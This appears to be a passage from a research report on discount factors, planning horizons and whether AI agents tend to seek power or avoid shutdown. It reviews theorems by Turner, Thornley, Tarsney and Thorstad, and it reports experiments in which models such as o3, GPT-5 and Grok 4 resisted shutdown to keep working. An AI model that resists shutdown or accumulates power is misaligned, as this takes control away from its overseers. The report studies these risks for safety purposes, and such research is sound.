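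If better models usually favour longer horizons, developers who choose γ purely for performance will tend to raise it as their models improve. They would then lengthen a horizon that they had kept short to cope with a poor model. As-if discounting would disappear for much the same reason, but without developers changing the horizon themselves. If developers keep a horizon short for safety, they have to keep it short even when a longer one would score better.

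### What language models choose

Researchers have also measured how language models trade off the present and the future, mostly by asking them the kinds of questions about money that psychologists and economists ask people. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the future sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and an exponential one fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale.

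Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic discount curve doesn't establish this by itself, because it can be very steep. With α = 1 per month, a payment five years away would count for less than 2% of its value. They also excluded models with inconsistent answers from the main analysis, so the result describes only models whose choices formed a sensible curve.

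Other studies have found more direct signs of patience. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven language models with people in 53 countries, and the models clustered at the patient end of the scale. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reported hyperbolic discount rates below 0.005 for models, compared with about 0.013 for people. If those are daily rates, as is usual for the questionnaire used in that paper, a model would give a payment 100 days away at least 67% of its full weight, and a typical person about 43%.

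But many of the answers don't reflect a stable preference. Several models in *Artificial Finance* had discount factors above 1, which would mean preferring to receive the same sum later. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting. Most models didn't show the expected pattern, in which a longer delay makes waiting less attractive and a larger payment makes it more attractive.

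Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. They offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline between one and five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Of 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines.

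Small changes in wording can also greatly change a model's answers. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked how much money a model would accept for making its user wait an hour, and varied the user's country. Under two versions of the question, Mistral Large 3's average for each continent was between about $9 and $18. Under a third version with the same meaning, it gave $25, the highest value the researchers allowed, for all 193 countries. The experiment measured the price of a wait, not discounting, but it shows how unreliable a single questionnaire can be.

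Larger models may be more consistent without having preferences of their own. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models standard psychological tests, including a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. They found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more like people's. Models learn from human writing, so a hyperbolic curve might show only that they have become better at reproducing human answers.

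### What the questionnaires leave open

Even consistent answers wouldn't reveal why a model prefers money now. It might discount the future, be unsure what the money will be worth, or doubt that the payment will arrive. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, report that language models represent risk and time preferences in linked ways, which makes these explanations harder to separate. A model might also be applying what it knows about interest rates, since even a patient person has a reason to want $1,000 early if they can invest it.

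Some of these problems have partial remedies. *EconEvals* (2025) pairs its measure of patience with scores for the model's ability to do a closely related task with a clear right answer and for the consistency of its choices. Researchers could also borrow the test that separates poor foresight from impatience, by giving a model a reliable forecast of each option's results and checking whether it becomes more patient.

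Asking a model to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later may not show how far ahead its goals reach, because making that choice is very different from carrying out a long project. The model has no use for the money, and it usually answers in a single step, with no chance to prepare anything. An agent could give impatient answers about money and still pursue a distant goal it had learned in training, or give patient answers and lose track of its task within an hour. To measure how far ahead it looks, researchers would have to watch it act on tasks where early steps bring benefits only much later, and vary how well it can predict the result.

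## Whether longer horizons make agents seek power

Gaining power usually means giving something up early for later benefits. A company that builds a second factory earns less this year to earn more for decades, and it has no reason to build if it ignores those decades. For the same reason, an AI agent that looks further ahead might be more inclined to gather resources or stop people from switching it off.

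The usual argument that AI agents will seek power doesn't refer to patience. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some means are useful for almost any goal. An agent that delivers coffee and one that proves theorems would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither can achieve anything once it is switched off, a point the AI researcher Stuart Russell also makes with the example of a robot fetching coffee. If this thesis of *instrumental convergence* is right, people can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals.

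### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the argument into mathematics. They treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it by averaging over goals. Pick a reward function R at random and work out V*(s), the most discounted reward an agent could expect from state s if R were its goal. The power of the state is the average over many such draws, with two adjustments:

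power(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't influence. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns a discounted total into an average per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state of the coffee robot's world has a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of a single draw, 1/2. A robot that can move to either of two rooms and stay there can pick the better one, so its power is the average of the higher of two draws, 2/3. With nine rooms, its power is 9/10.

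Some goals give an agent no reason to seek power. A robot rewarded only for being off, for example, will switch itself off. Turner and colleagues therefore make a claim about most reward functions, and they define "most" by swapping rewards between states. Suppose the robot can go straight to the kitchen, the lab or its off state, and the rewards are 3, 1 and 0. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the three states. The off state gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four.

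The general proof uses the same idea. One action offers more options than another if the futures it leads to include a copy of the other's futures, with the states relabelled. Any reward function that favours the action with fewer options has a counterpart, made by swapping rewards between states, that favours the action with more. So at least as many reward functions favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer.

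### Which results depend on the discount factor

Thorstad (2026) sets out two of these theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Both hold for every γ below 1. For most reward functions, a state with more options has at least as much power. And if two actions lead to separate regions, moving towards the one with more options is at least as likely to be the best choice. Discounting can remove this tendency but can't reverse it. For example, when γ is 0, only the next state's reward counts, so if rewards are random and independent, every next state is equally likely to be the best.

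These theorems require the larger set of futures to match the smaller one step by step. Shutdown often doesn't meet this requirement, because a robot that switches itself off reaches its final state immediately, while one that stays on may have to cross a corridor before it reaches a state where it could remain. The main result of Turner and colleagues about shutdown therefore concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* explains that the paths no longer have to match for such agents, because only where they can end up matters. These agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves them only one place to end up. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

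A small calculation shows how much the discount factor can matter. Suppose the robot can either switch itself off or walk down a corridor to one of nine rooms and stay there, and that the reward for each state is again a random number between 0 and 1. If the corridor takes k steps, the chance that staying on is the better choice is

½(1 − γᵏ) + 0.9γᵏ

The first term comes from the corridor, where the robot has no choice, and the second from the rooms, where it picks the best of nine.

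| γ | Corridor of 1 step | Corridor of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 77% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 88% |

A figure of 50% means no tendency toward staying on or shutting off. When the rooms are 40 steps away, a γ of 0.9 removes almost all of the tendency to stay on. When the rooms are close, even a robot with γ = 0.5, which looks about two steps ahead, usually does better by staying on.

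Whether discounting prevents power-seeking therefore depends on how soon power would become useful to the agent. Discounting discourages schemes that take a long time to benefit the agent but does little to discourage quick ones. A more capable agent might need fewer steps to benefit from the same resources, and so become more inclined to seek them even if γ stays the same.

### What a patient agent would pay to stay on

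In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without averaging over goals. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to influence whether they press it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

The First Theorem covers an agent that can make the button more or less likely to be pressed without hindering its other goals. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and try to cause it if it prefers what happens when the button is pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

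An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this problem, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have one. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, with 0 to 5 facts in either, and between runs of equal length it prefers more facts. That makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. Suppose the agent's preferences are consistent and it can compare every pair. If it is indifferent between a short run with four facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, which limits indifference to six of the 36 pairs.

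Interfering with a button normally takes time and resources, which might be enough to put an agent off. The Third Theorem shows why patient agents may pay anyway. Suppose the agent ranks three plans in this order:

1. 40 facts today and 65 tomorrow
2. 50 facts today and 50 tomorrow
3. 60 facts today and 35 tomorrow

This agent is patient enough to give up 10 facts today for 15 more tomorrow. Another possible plan is to discover 50 facts today and then shut down. If the agent likes this shutdown plan no better than plan 2, it must prefer plan 1 to the shutdown plan, so it would give up 10 facts today to be running tomorrow. If it likes the shutdown plan better than plan 2, it must also prefer the shutdown plan to plan 3, so it would give up 10 facts today to be off tomorrow. In both cases, it would give up facts today to influence whether it is shut down tomorrow. A more patient agent will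 sacrifice more now for the same later gain.

In another of Thornley's examples, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it would give up all 50 to prevent a shutdown at the second step. An agent with a constant discount factor γ would make this trade if γ is above about 0.5.

The coffee robot would give up more to avoid shutdown if it had a longer horizon. Suppose it delivers one coffee per step, values nothing else, and discounts future coffees by a factor of γ per step. If people will switch it off in T steps unless it acts now, the most it would give up now to prevent that is γᵀ/(1−γ) coffees, which increases as γ approaches 1.

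| γ | Shutdown in 1 step | In 10 steps | In 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.5 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 90 | 37 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 990 | 905 |

The robot with γ = 0.9 has almost no reason to prepare for a shutdown 100 steps away, but it would still give up nine coffees to prevent a shutdown at the next step. Discounting the future more heavily would make it start preparing later and give up fewer coffees, but it would still have a reason to keep the button from being pressed.

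Thornley thinks training impatient agents is promising but warns that impatience also makes them less useful. The approach works only if people can ensure that an agent would lose more by interfering than it is willing to give up. In this example, the prospect of losing ten coffees would always deter the robot with γ = 0.9, but it would take a loss of about a thousand to deter the one with γ = 0.999.

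An agent could also avoid the Third Theorem by not comparing everything on one scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a game between a person and an AI assistant. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. An agent that ranked obeying a shutdown request above making coffee in this sense wouldn't disobey one for any number of coffees, however patient it was. Developers would still have to find a way to train an agent to have this ranking.

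### When power-seeking is predictable

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) leaves out discounting. Its agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. Delay makes no difference to the agent, so it is in effect perfectly patient. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

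An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to pick the more powerful of two options if that option allows everything the other does and more. Survival comes close to meeting this condition, since a working agent could get much the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. If the more powerful option extends the range of outcomes the agent can reach in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to pick it and will accept some risk to get it.

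Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict all such choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, with the other nine at about 8% each.

| Agent's goal | Value of A | Value of B |
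|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome (worth 0, the rest worth 1) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Reach one good outcome (worth 1, the rest worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers A and one that is hard to please prefers B, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

By contrast, an agent with absolute power, able to bring about any outcome with certainty, would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most agents with a good chance of getting it would be tempted, unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what agents do in a world of many powerful rivals, where none can hope for such control.

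Control on that scale would presumably take a long time to acquire, so a sufficiently impatient agent would ignore it, even though it is the prize that makes power-seeking most predictable. Suppose an agent earns 0.3 units per step and could earn 1 unit per step forever after a period of earning nothing. It would accept a wait of up to 11 steps with γ = 0.9, 119 steps with γ = 0.99 and 1,203 steps with γ = 0.999.

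### From staying on to taking control

An agent could avoid shutdown without trying to disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently deprive humanity of control. Money is useful for almost any goal, but most people don't rob banks to get it, because they also care about other people and the law. A tendency to avoid shutdown might explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but it wouldn't explain why the agent was trying.

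This objection succeeds against the theorems themselves, because a proof that a robot would prefer nine rooms to one doesn't show how it would treat the people in them. Thorstad also cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people could leave an agent with fewer options, because it would have fewer agents to deal with. Tarsney agrees that power doesn't have to come at others' expense. If several friends order a pizza and each will accept whatever anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. But Tarsney expects agents to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

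Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the counting of reward functions. Designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has 91 states and the robot's other choice is the nine rooms, an extremely patient robot with random rewards would choose Dreamland 91% of the time. If this prediction is right, designers can solve the problem by adding states. But a sensible agent might regard all the dreams as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour and the original result is much weaker.

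The Dreamland example shows a weakness in the counting argument, whose answer depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. The example doesn't affect Thornley's theorems, because they start from the agent's preferences and don't involve counting. It also doesn't affect Tarsney's simplest result, which applies when one option allows everything another does.

Thorstad also objects that swapping rewards doesn't show which goals an agent is likely to have. We can imagine swapping the values of a person who assigns 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her, but a normal upbringing rarely produces someone with the swapped values. Thorstad expects training to make harmful goals similarly unlikely, and reports that GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons when asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. This is weak evidence, since a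 model can give the right answer in conversation and still act badly as an agent.

Turner and colleagues concede in a later version of their paper that a reward function doesn't always describe what a trained agent wants. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to agents that don't choose optimally. The results hold if changing some setting, such as the goal, can redirect the agent towards many different outcomes. Turner adds that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead an agent to seek it. Their extension answers the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's point about goals, because developers don't choose the settings at random. Tarsney doesn't claim that they do, but notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be alarming.

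### What a shutdown request changes

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley's First Theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request can likewise change an agent's choice, because it is a warning that continuing may do serious harm and because an agent that respects people's wishes will object to ignoring it. Such an agent would no longer have the indifference to interfering with the button that the theorem requires.

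The warning works only if the agent gives enough weight to the harm, so a long horizon can make an agent safer. Suppose the robot would gain 90 units by carrying on, and a request to stop leads it to estimate a 10% chance of losing 3,000 units a hundred steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expected loss counts as 110 units, so the robot stops. With γ = 0.9, it counts as 0.008 units, so the robot carries on.

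Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but doubted that developers could be sure the dislike was general and strong enough. A patient agent might give up a lot to get around the button. Thorstad replies that this training is needed only if the agent would otherwise be willing to cause a catastrophe. They therefore disagree largely about how reliably training makes agents care about people, which Thornley's theorems don't address.

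Thorstad also examines a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that does account for training. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the training situations. If a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state the agent could keep returning to gives a function that favours staying on, if γ is high enough. When there are many such states, only a small minority of the functions favour shutdown.

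Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained systems apply what they have learned to similar cases. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino one either, however many other things they could do with it. This is a fair criticism of using the theorem to predict how trained systems will behave. The theorem depends on a high γ, though, which matches the corridor example, where the discount factor determines whether distant options can outweigh an immediate shutdown.

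### Evidence from trained agents

In tests, some language models have resisted shutdown to finish a task. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and continued with the problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

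Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2% when they said that this instruction took priority over all others. In a separate study, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from conflicting instructions, although Grok 4's results suggest that they aren't the only cause.

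These results are only weak evidence about the effect of long horizons. The shutdown was imminent and would have interrupted the current task, so even a model with no goals beyond the next few problems could have had a reason to resist. The researchers varied the instructions but didn't vary the time horizon of the rewards used in training. The 13 models also differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

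In the Camera Dropbox experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied the agents' horizon, and only agents with a longer horizon learned to block the camera. Blocking it kept the episode going, so it resembles avoiding a shutdown, and the result is what we would expect from the Third Theorem. But the researchers built the opportunity into a small grid, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents would find such opportunities elsewhere, or whether they would seek power for general use.

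Other researchers have tried to keep agents patient without giving them a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where they could press a button to make a run last longer. Training rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in a run of any given length, but not for preferring one length to another. They learned to collect nearly the maximum for each length while choosing between the lengths almost at random.

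Thorstad objects that this indifference can make an agent achieve less. If a short run yields one coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that picks each half the time collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. The loss may be worth accepting where a long run is dangerous, but it would be wasteful for an agent doing useful work.

Researchers could test the effect of patience more directly by training copies of one model with different discount factors, then letting each copy give up early reward for more control later. They would also need to vary the delay before that control yields reward, since a short horizon should matter most when the delay is long. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns any trajectory, or record of an agent's steps, into a shutdown test, which might help researchers repeat the comparison at many points in a long task.

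## Whether a coarse view of the future weakens the incentive to seek power

Patient agents might seek less power if their view of the future were coarse, because a plan for gaining power usually depends on details. The coffee robot can't plan to tamper with its delivery counter next Thursday if its model of Thursday leaves out the counter. Even a detailed plan would probably fail if the distant future is as unpredictable as Barak and Edelman think.

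But a coarse view of the future can also give an agent a reason to gather power. A traveller who doesn't know what a trip will involve packs cash, a phone and spare clothes in case they're needed. An agent that can't tell what it will need has a similar reason to collect whatever is useful for many purposes, such as money and computing power, and to avoid being switched off.

Both arguments can be right, since a coarse view of the future can keep an agent from seeing a specific plan for gaining power and still make general resources attractive to it. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how the agent values a future it can't represent in detail.

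### Paying for a longer menu

Economists have a precise version of the second argument. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) analyses choices between *menus*, which are sets of options from which a person later picks one. Suppose a diner has to book one of two restaurants months ahead. One serves only fish, and the other serves fish and steak. On the night, the diner is equally likely to be in either of two moods.

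| | Value in a fish mood | Value in a steak mood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Steak | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Better of the two | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The fish restaurant is worth 7 on average and the one with both dishes is worth 9, so the diner would pay up to 2 units more for the longer menu. A diner who was sure of wanting fish would pay nothing extra.

Kreps's theorem works backwards from a person's choices between menus to the beliefs that would explain them. It requires a consistent ranking that meets two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any shorter menu it contains. And if adding certain items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a longer version of that menu mustn't improve it either. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by

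V(menu) = sum over possible tastes of the value of the best item for that taste

In the example, this gives 10 + 4 = 14 for the fish menu and 10 + 8 = 18 for the longer one.

The theorem can also describe an agent whose goals never change. A "taste" here is a ranking of the items on the menu, and circumstances can change that ranking just as moods can. For example, a robot that always wants to deliver coffee will need the lift on some days and the ramp on others. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, by Krishna and Sadowski, extends Kreps's approach to repeated choices, using Bellman equations like those in reinforcement learning.

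### Knowing that the picture is incomplete

Kreps later reinterpreted the model to cover people who can't list everything that might happen. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider someone who can describe the future only as "something happens" but knows that this leaves things out. That person only has to recognize that the missing events could change which option is best, not imagine what they are. They proved that if one person values extra options whenever another does, and perhaps in other cases too, the first acts as if they allow for at least as wide a range of future preferences that make flexibility useful. Nehring (1999) also treats the desire for flexibility as a possible response to surprises that people expect but can't specify.

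This argument works only if the agent knows that its picture of the future is incomplete. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, describe people who overlook some of their future tastes entirely. A diner who never imagines wanting steak won't pay extra for a menu that includes it. Likewise, an agent that mistakes its picture for the whole future will see no reason to prepare for needs the picture omits.

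Flexibility is also worth less if the agent will learn nothing more before it has to choose. If the diner had to order before finding out which mood they were in, the longer menu would be worth 7, the same as fish alone. *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity* (Epstein, Marinacci and Seo, 2007) models people who know their picture is coarse, both when they expect to learn the details before they choose and when they don't.

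In the first model, people can't settle on one set of probabilities, so they judge each menu by the least favourable set they consider possible. If the diner puts the chance of being in the mood for fish somewhere between 20% and 80%, the fish menu is worth 5.2 and the longer one 8.4. The extra dish is now worth 3.2 units to the diner instead of 2. In the second model, the diner still has only a coarse picture when ordering. If the diner judges each dish by its worst case, fish is worth 4 and steak 2, so adding steak to the menu has no benefit unless the diner is willing to choose between the dishes by tossing a coin, which has an expected value of 6 in either mood.

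Planning in outline and filling in the detail later makes long-range planning manageable. It also gives an agent good reason to keep its options open, because the agent expects to know more by the time it chooses.

### One outcome or a choice of three

An example original to this report shows how much the method of valuing a coarse state can matter. An agent chooses between two branches. One leads to a single outcome, and the other leads, one step later, to a choice among three outcomes. The four outcomes have independent random values, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

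Let Y be the value of the single outcome. The chance that Y is below any given number between 0 and 1 is equal to that number. The probability that the agent prefers the wider branch is therefore the average value it assigns to that branch:

- With full detail, the agent compares Y with γ times the best of the three values. The chance that all three are below x is x³, so the best averages ∫(1 − x³)dx from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. The probability is 0.75γ.
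- If the agent merges the three outcomes and uses their average value, that average has a mean of 1/2. The probability is 0.5γ.
- If the agent doesn't know the three values but knows it will be able to pick the best, it expects 3/4. The probability is 0.75γ again.

The last column below shows what each agent gets on average when γ = 1, assuming it picks the best of the three whenever it takes the wider branch.

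| How the agent values the wider branch | Prefers it, γ = 1 | Prefers it, γ = 0.9 | Average value obtained, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 75% | 67.5% | 0.80 |
| Merged, at the average | 50% | 45% | 0.76 |
| Merged, as a choice still open | 75% | 67.5% | 0.78 |

Averaging removes the tendency to prefer the branch with more options, with a small loss in performance. With nine outcomes instead of three, the detailed agent would prefer the wider branch 90% of the time at γ = 1, while the averaging agent would still prefer it only 50% of the time. But an agent that knows it will have a choice keeps the full tendency, even if it knows nothing about the outcomes.

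Coarseness can also strengthen the tendency. So far the agent has known Y exactly. If its view of Y, the single outcome, is as vague as its view of the others, it values Y at 0.5 and the choice of three at 0.75γ, so it always takes the wider branch when γ is above 2/3. With full detail and γ = 1, a quarter of agents would take the narrow branch because they could see that it led to the best outcome. The vague agent can't see this, so it chooses the branch with more options.

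Whether a coarse view of the future weakens the incentive to seek power depends on whether the agent values a coarse state as an average over the outcomes it covers or as a set of choices still open to the agent.

### How existing planners value a coarse state

Planners that merge states usually average over them. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent describes each situation by a set of simple facts, and the theory behind it averages rewards and transitions over all detailed states that fit the same facts. If the three outcomes at the fork fitted the same facts, such a planner would value the wider branch at their average.

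Baum and colleagues' planner also averages over the features it ignores, but the ostrich effect shows that averaging can produce bad plans when the planner treats fixed unknown facts as if they could change. At the fork, an agent making this mistake could plan to leave and come back until it got a good outcome. Averaging makes a vague branch less appealing only if the planner keeps those facts fixed.

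When a planner uses options, the values it computes include the ability to choose between them later, because its Bellman equation takes the maximum over the available options. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris designed their abstract models to preserve the value of planning with a given set of skills, which includes the value of choosing between those skills later.

H-JEPA searches for a coarse path that ends near a picture of the goal. It uses neither rule, and it doesn't score a state higher for leaving other routes open.

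A single planner can also use both rules, taking the maximum over a few long actions and averaging over everything its outline omits. It would then value flexibility only in the features the outline records. If those features include money or access to buildings, omitting smaller details would do little to weaken its incentive to seek power.

### Chess pieces as stand-ins for victory

Chess programs that search to a cut-off show how general resources can take the place of a distant goal. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon suggested scoring the position at the cut-off mainly by material, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. A smaller term for mobility adds 0.1 points for each legal move, so ten extra moves are worth as much as a pawn. The program then subtracts the opponent's total from its own.

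A program that could search every game to its end wouldn't need these scores, because it could compute whether each position was won, drawn or lost. It would give up its queen whenever that forced a win. Shannon's program collects pieces because it can't search that far, and it doesn't need a plan for using them.

This fits the argument that vagueness encourages an agent to gather resources, but it isn't independent evidence for that argument. Shannon chose material and mobility because experience had shown they usually help players win, so the program didn't work out their value from its own uncertainty. The score also treats the opponent's losses as equal to the program's gains, which suits a contest only one side can win but not most other tasks.

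### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is a more general measure of how much an agent can influence its future. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no wine to open. The measure is

empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of I(actions; later sensor readings)

where I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the readings reveal about the actions. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the agent can reach and tell apart.

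Suppose the coffee robot can move in four directions or stay still on a large open grid. It has 3,125 five-step action sequences, but they lead to only 61 squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits. In a corner it can reach 21 squares, which gives about 4.4 bits, and when it is switched off it has 0 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore avoid both corners and shutdown, even with no other goal. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open can produce power-seeking, even in an AI scientist that is only curious about the truth.

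A coarse view lowers an agent's estimate of its own empowerment. If the robot records only which of four rooms it is in, it can distinguish at most four situations among the 61 squares, so its estimate is at most 2 bits. Uncertainty about its present situation can also lower the estimate. Suppose a lift has two buttons, and their labels are swapped in one of two buildings. A robot that knows which building it is in can choose its floor, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it thinks both buildings are equally likely, each button seems equally likely to lead to either floor, so it has no empowerment. Salge and colleagues give a general result that coarser knowledge of the current state never raises empowerment.

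But a lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker incentive, because the agent compares states. If its estimate fell by 4 bits in every state, it would make the same choices. Coarseness can also redirect the agent's efforts. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that an agent that computes empowerment only from location sensors will seek influence over its future location.

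Influence is also different from the ability to achieve goals. Turner and colleagues prefer their own measure of power to empowerment, partly because empowerment uses an arbitrary number of steps instead of a discount factor, and in some worlds the result keeps changing as that number alternates between odd and even.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that decides which set of controls a person can use. One set has seven switches unrelated to any of the person's four possible goals. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other set lets the person achieve any of the four goals but allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's information-theoretic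 empowerment would choose the unrelated switches.

A coarser description would prevent this mistake. If the robot recorded only which goals the person had achieved, all 512 switch histories would count as one. Leaving out detail can therefore direct an agent towards power that helps achieve a goal, which is good when a robot is trying to help someone but potentially dangerous when it seeks power for itself.

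### Whether flexibility threatens people

An agent can keep its options open without controlling anyone. It can also respond to a vague future by learning more. Tarsney points out that free information never reduces what an agent can achieve, because the agent can always ignore it and act as before. A robot that doesn't know whether it will need the lift or the ramp could ask which one will be working.

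Safety researchers also use option-preserving behaviour as a safeguard. Turner's thesis contains both the theorems on power-seeking and the case for attainable utility preservation, an impact penalty that protects an agent's ability to achieve other goals. Similarly, an agent that is unsure what it will need might leave machines intact and avoid irreversible changes to keep its options open.

The impact penalty can also cover gains in ability, whereas a diner in Kreps's model always accepts a longer menu if it is free. An agent that only wants more options has no reason to stop at those it already has. Thorstad describes shutdown as an extreme way of losing future options, so this agent could avoid damaging furniture and still resist being switched off. An agent that wants flexibility is most likely to threaten people when they control the options it wants to keep.

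### When options aren't worth their price

An agent usually has to give up some reward to keep its options open. At the fork, with γ = 1 and all four values unknown, the agent expects 0.75 from the wider branch and 0.5 from the narrow one, so it would give up at most 0.25 to have the choice of three. With γ = 0.9, it would give up at most 0.175.

Each further option also adds less than the one before. The best of n such outcomes averages n/(n+1), so a second option adds 0.167, a third adds 0.083 and a tenth adds 0.009. If acquiring each option reduced the agent's total value by 0.06, the agent would stop at three. However, this result depends on the values having a ceiling. If a few outcomes were vastly better than the rest, extra options could be worth acquiring for much longer.

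Extra options can even do harm. Dekel and colleagues drop Kreps's assumption that a longer menu is never worse, because people may benefit from committing themselves, find some options tempting, or struggle to compare many options. An agent with limited computation also struggles to compare many options, and planning in outline is meant to reduce the number it has to consider.

These drawbacks limit how much flexibility an agent will seek, but they don't cancel the effect of a vague view of the future. An agent unsure of what it will need would still give up more to get general resources than one that knew exactly, unless it averaged over possible futures in a way that left out the benefit of choosing later.

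### Learned values and missing experiments

Many agents learn the value of distant states from experience instead of calculating it, and a learned value may match neither rule. Suppose a neural network learns the value of the three-way choice by observing an agent's results. If the agent picks at random, the network learns 0.5, the average. If the agent always picks the best option, the network learns 0.75. If the agent picks the best option 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, the network learns 0.675.

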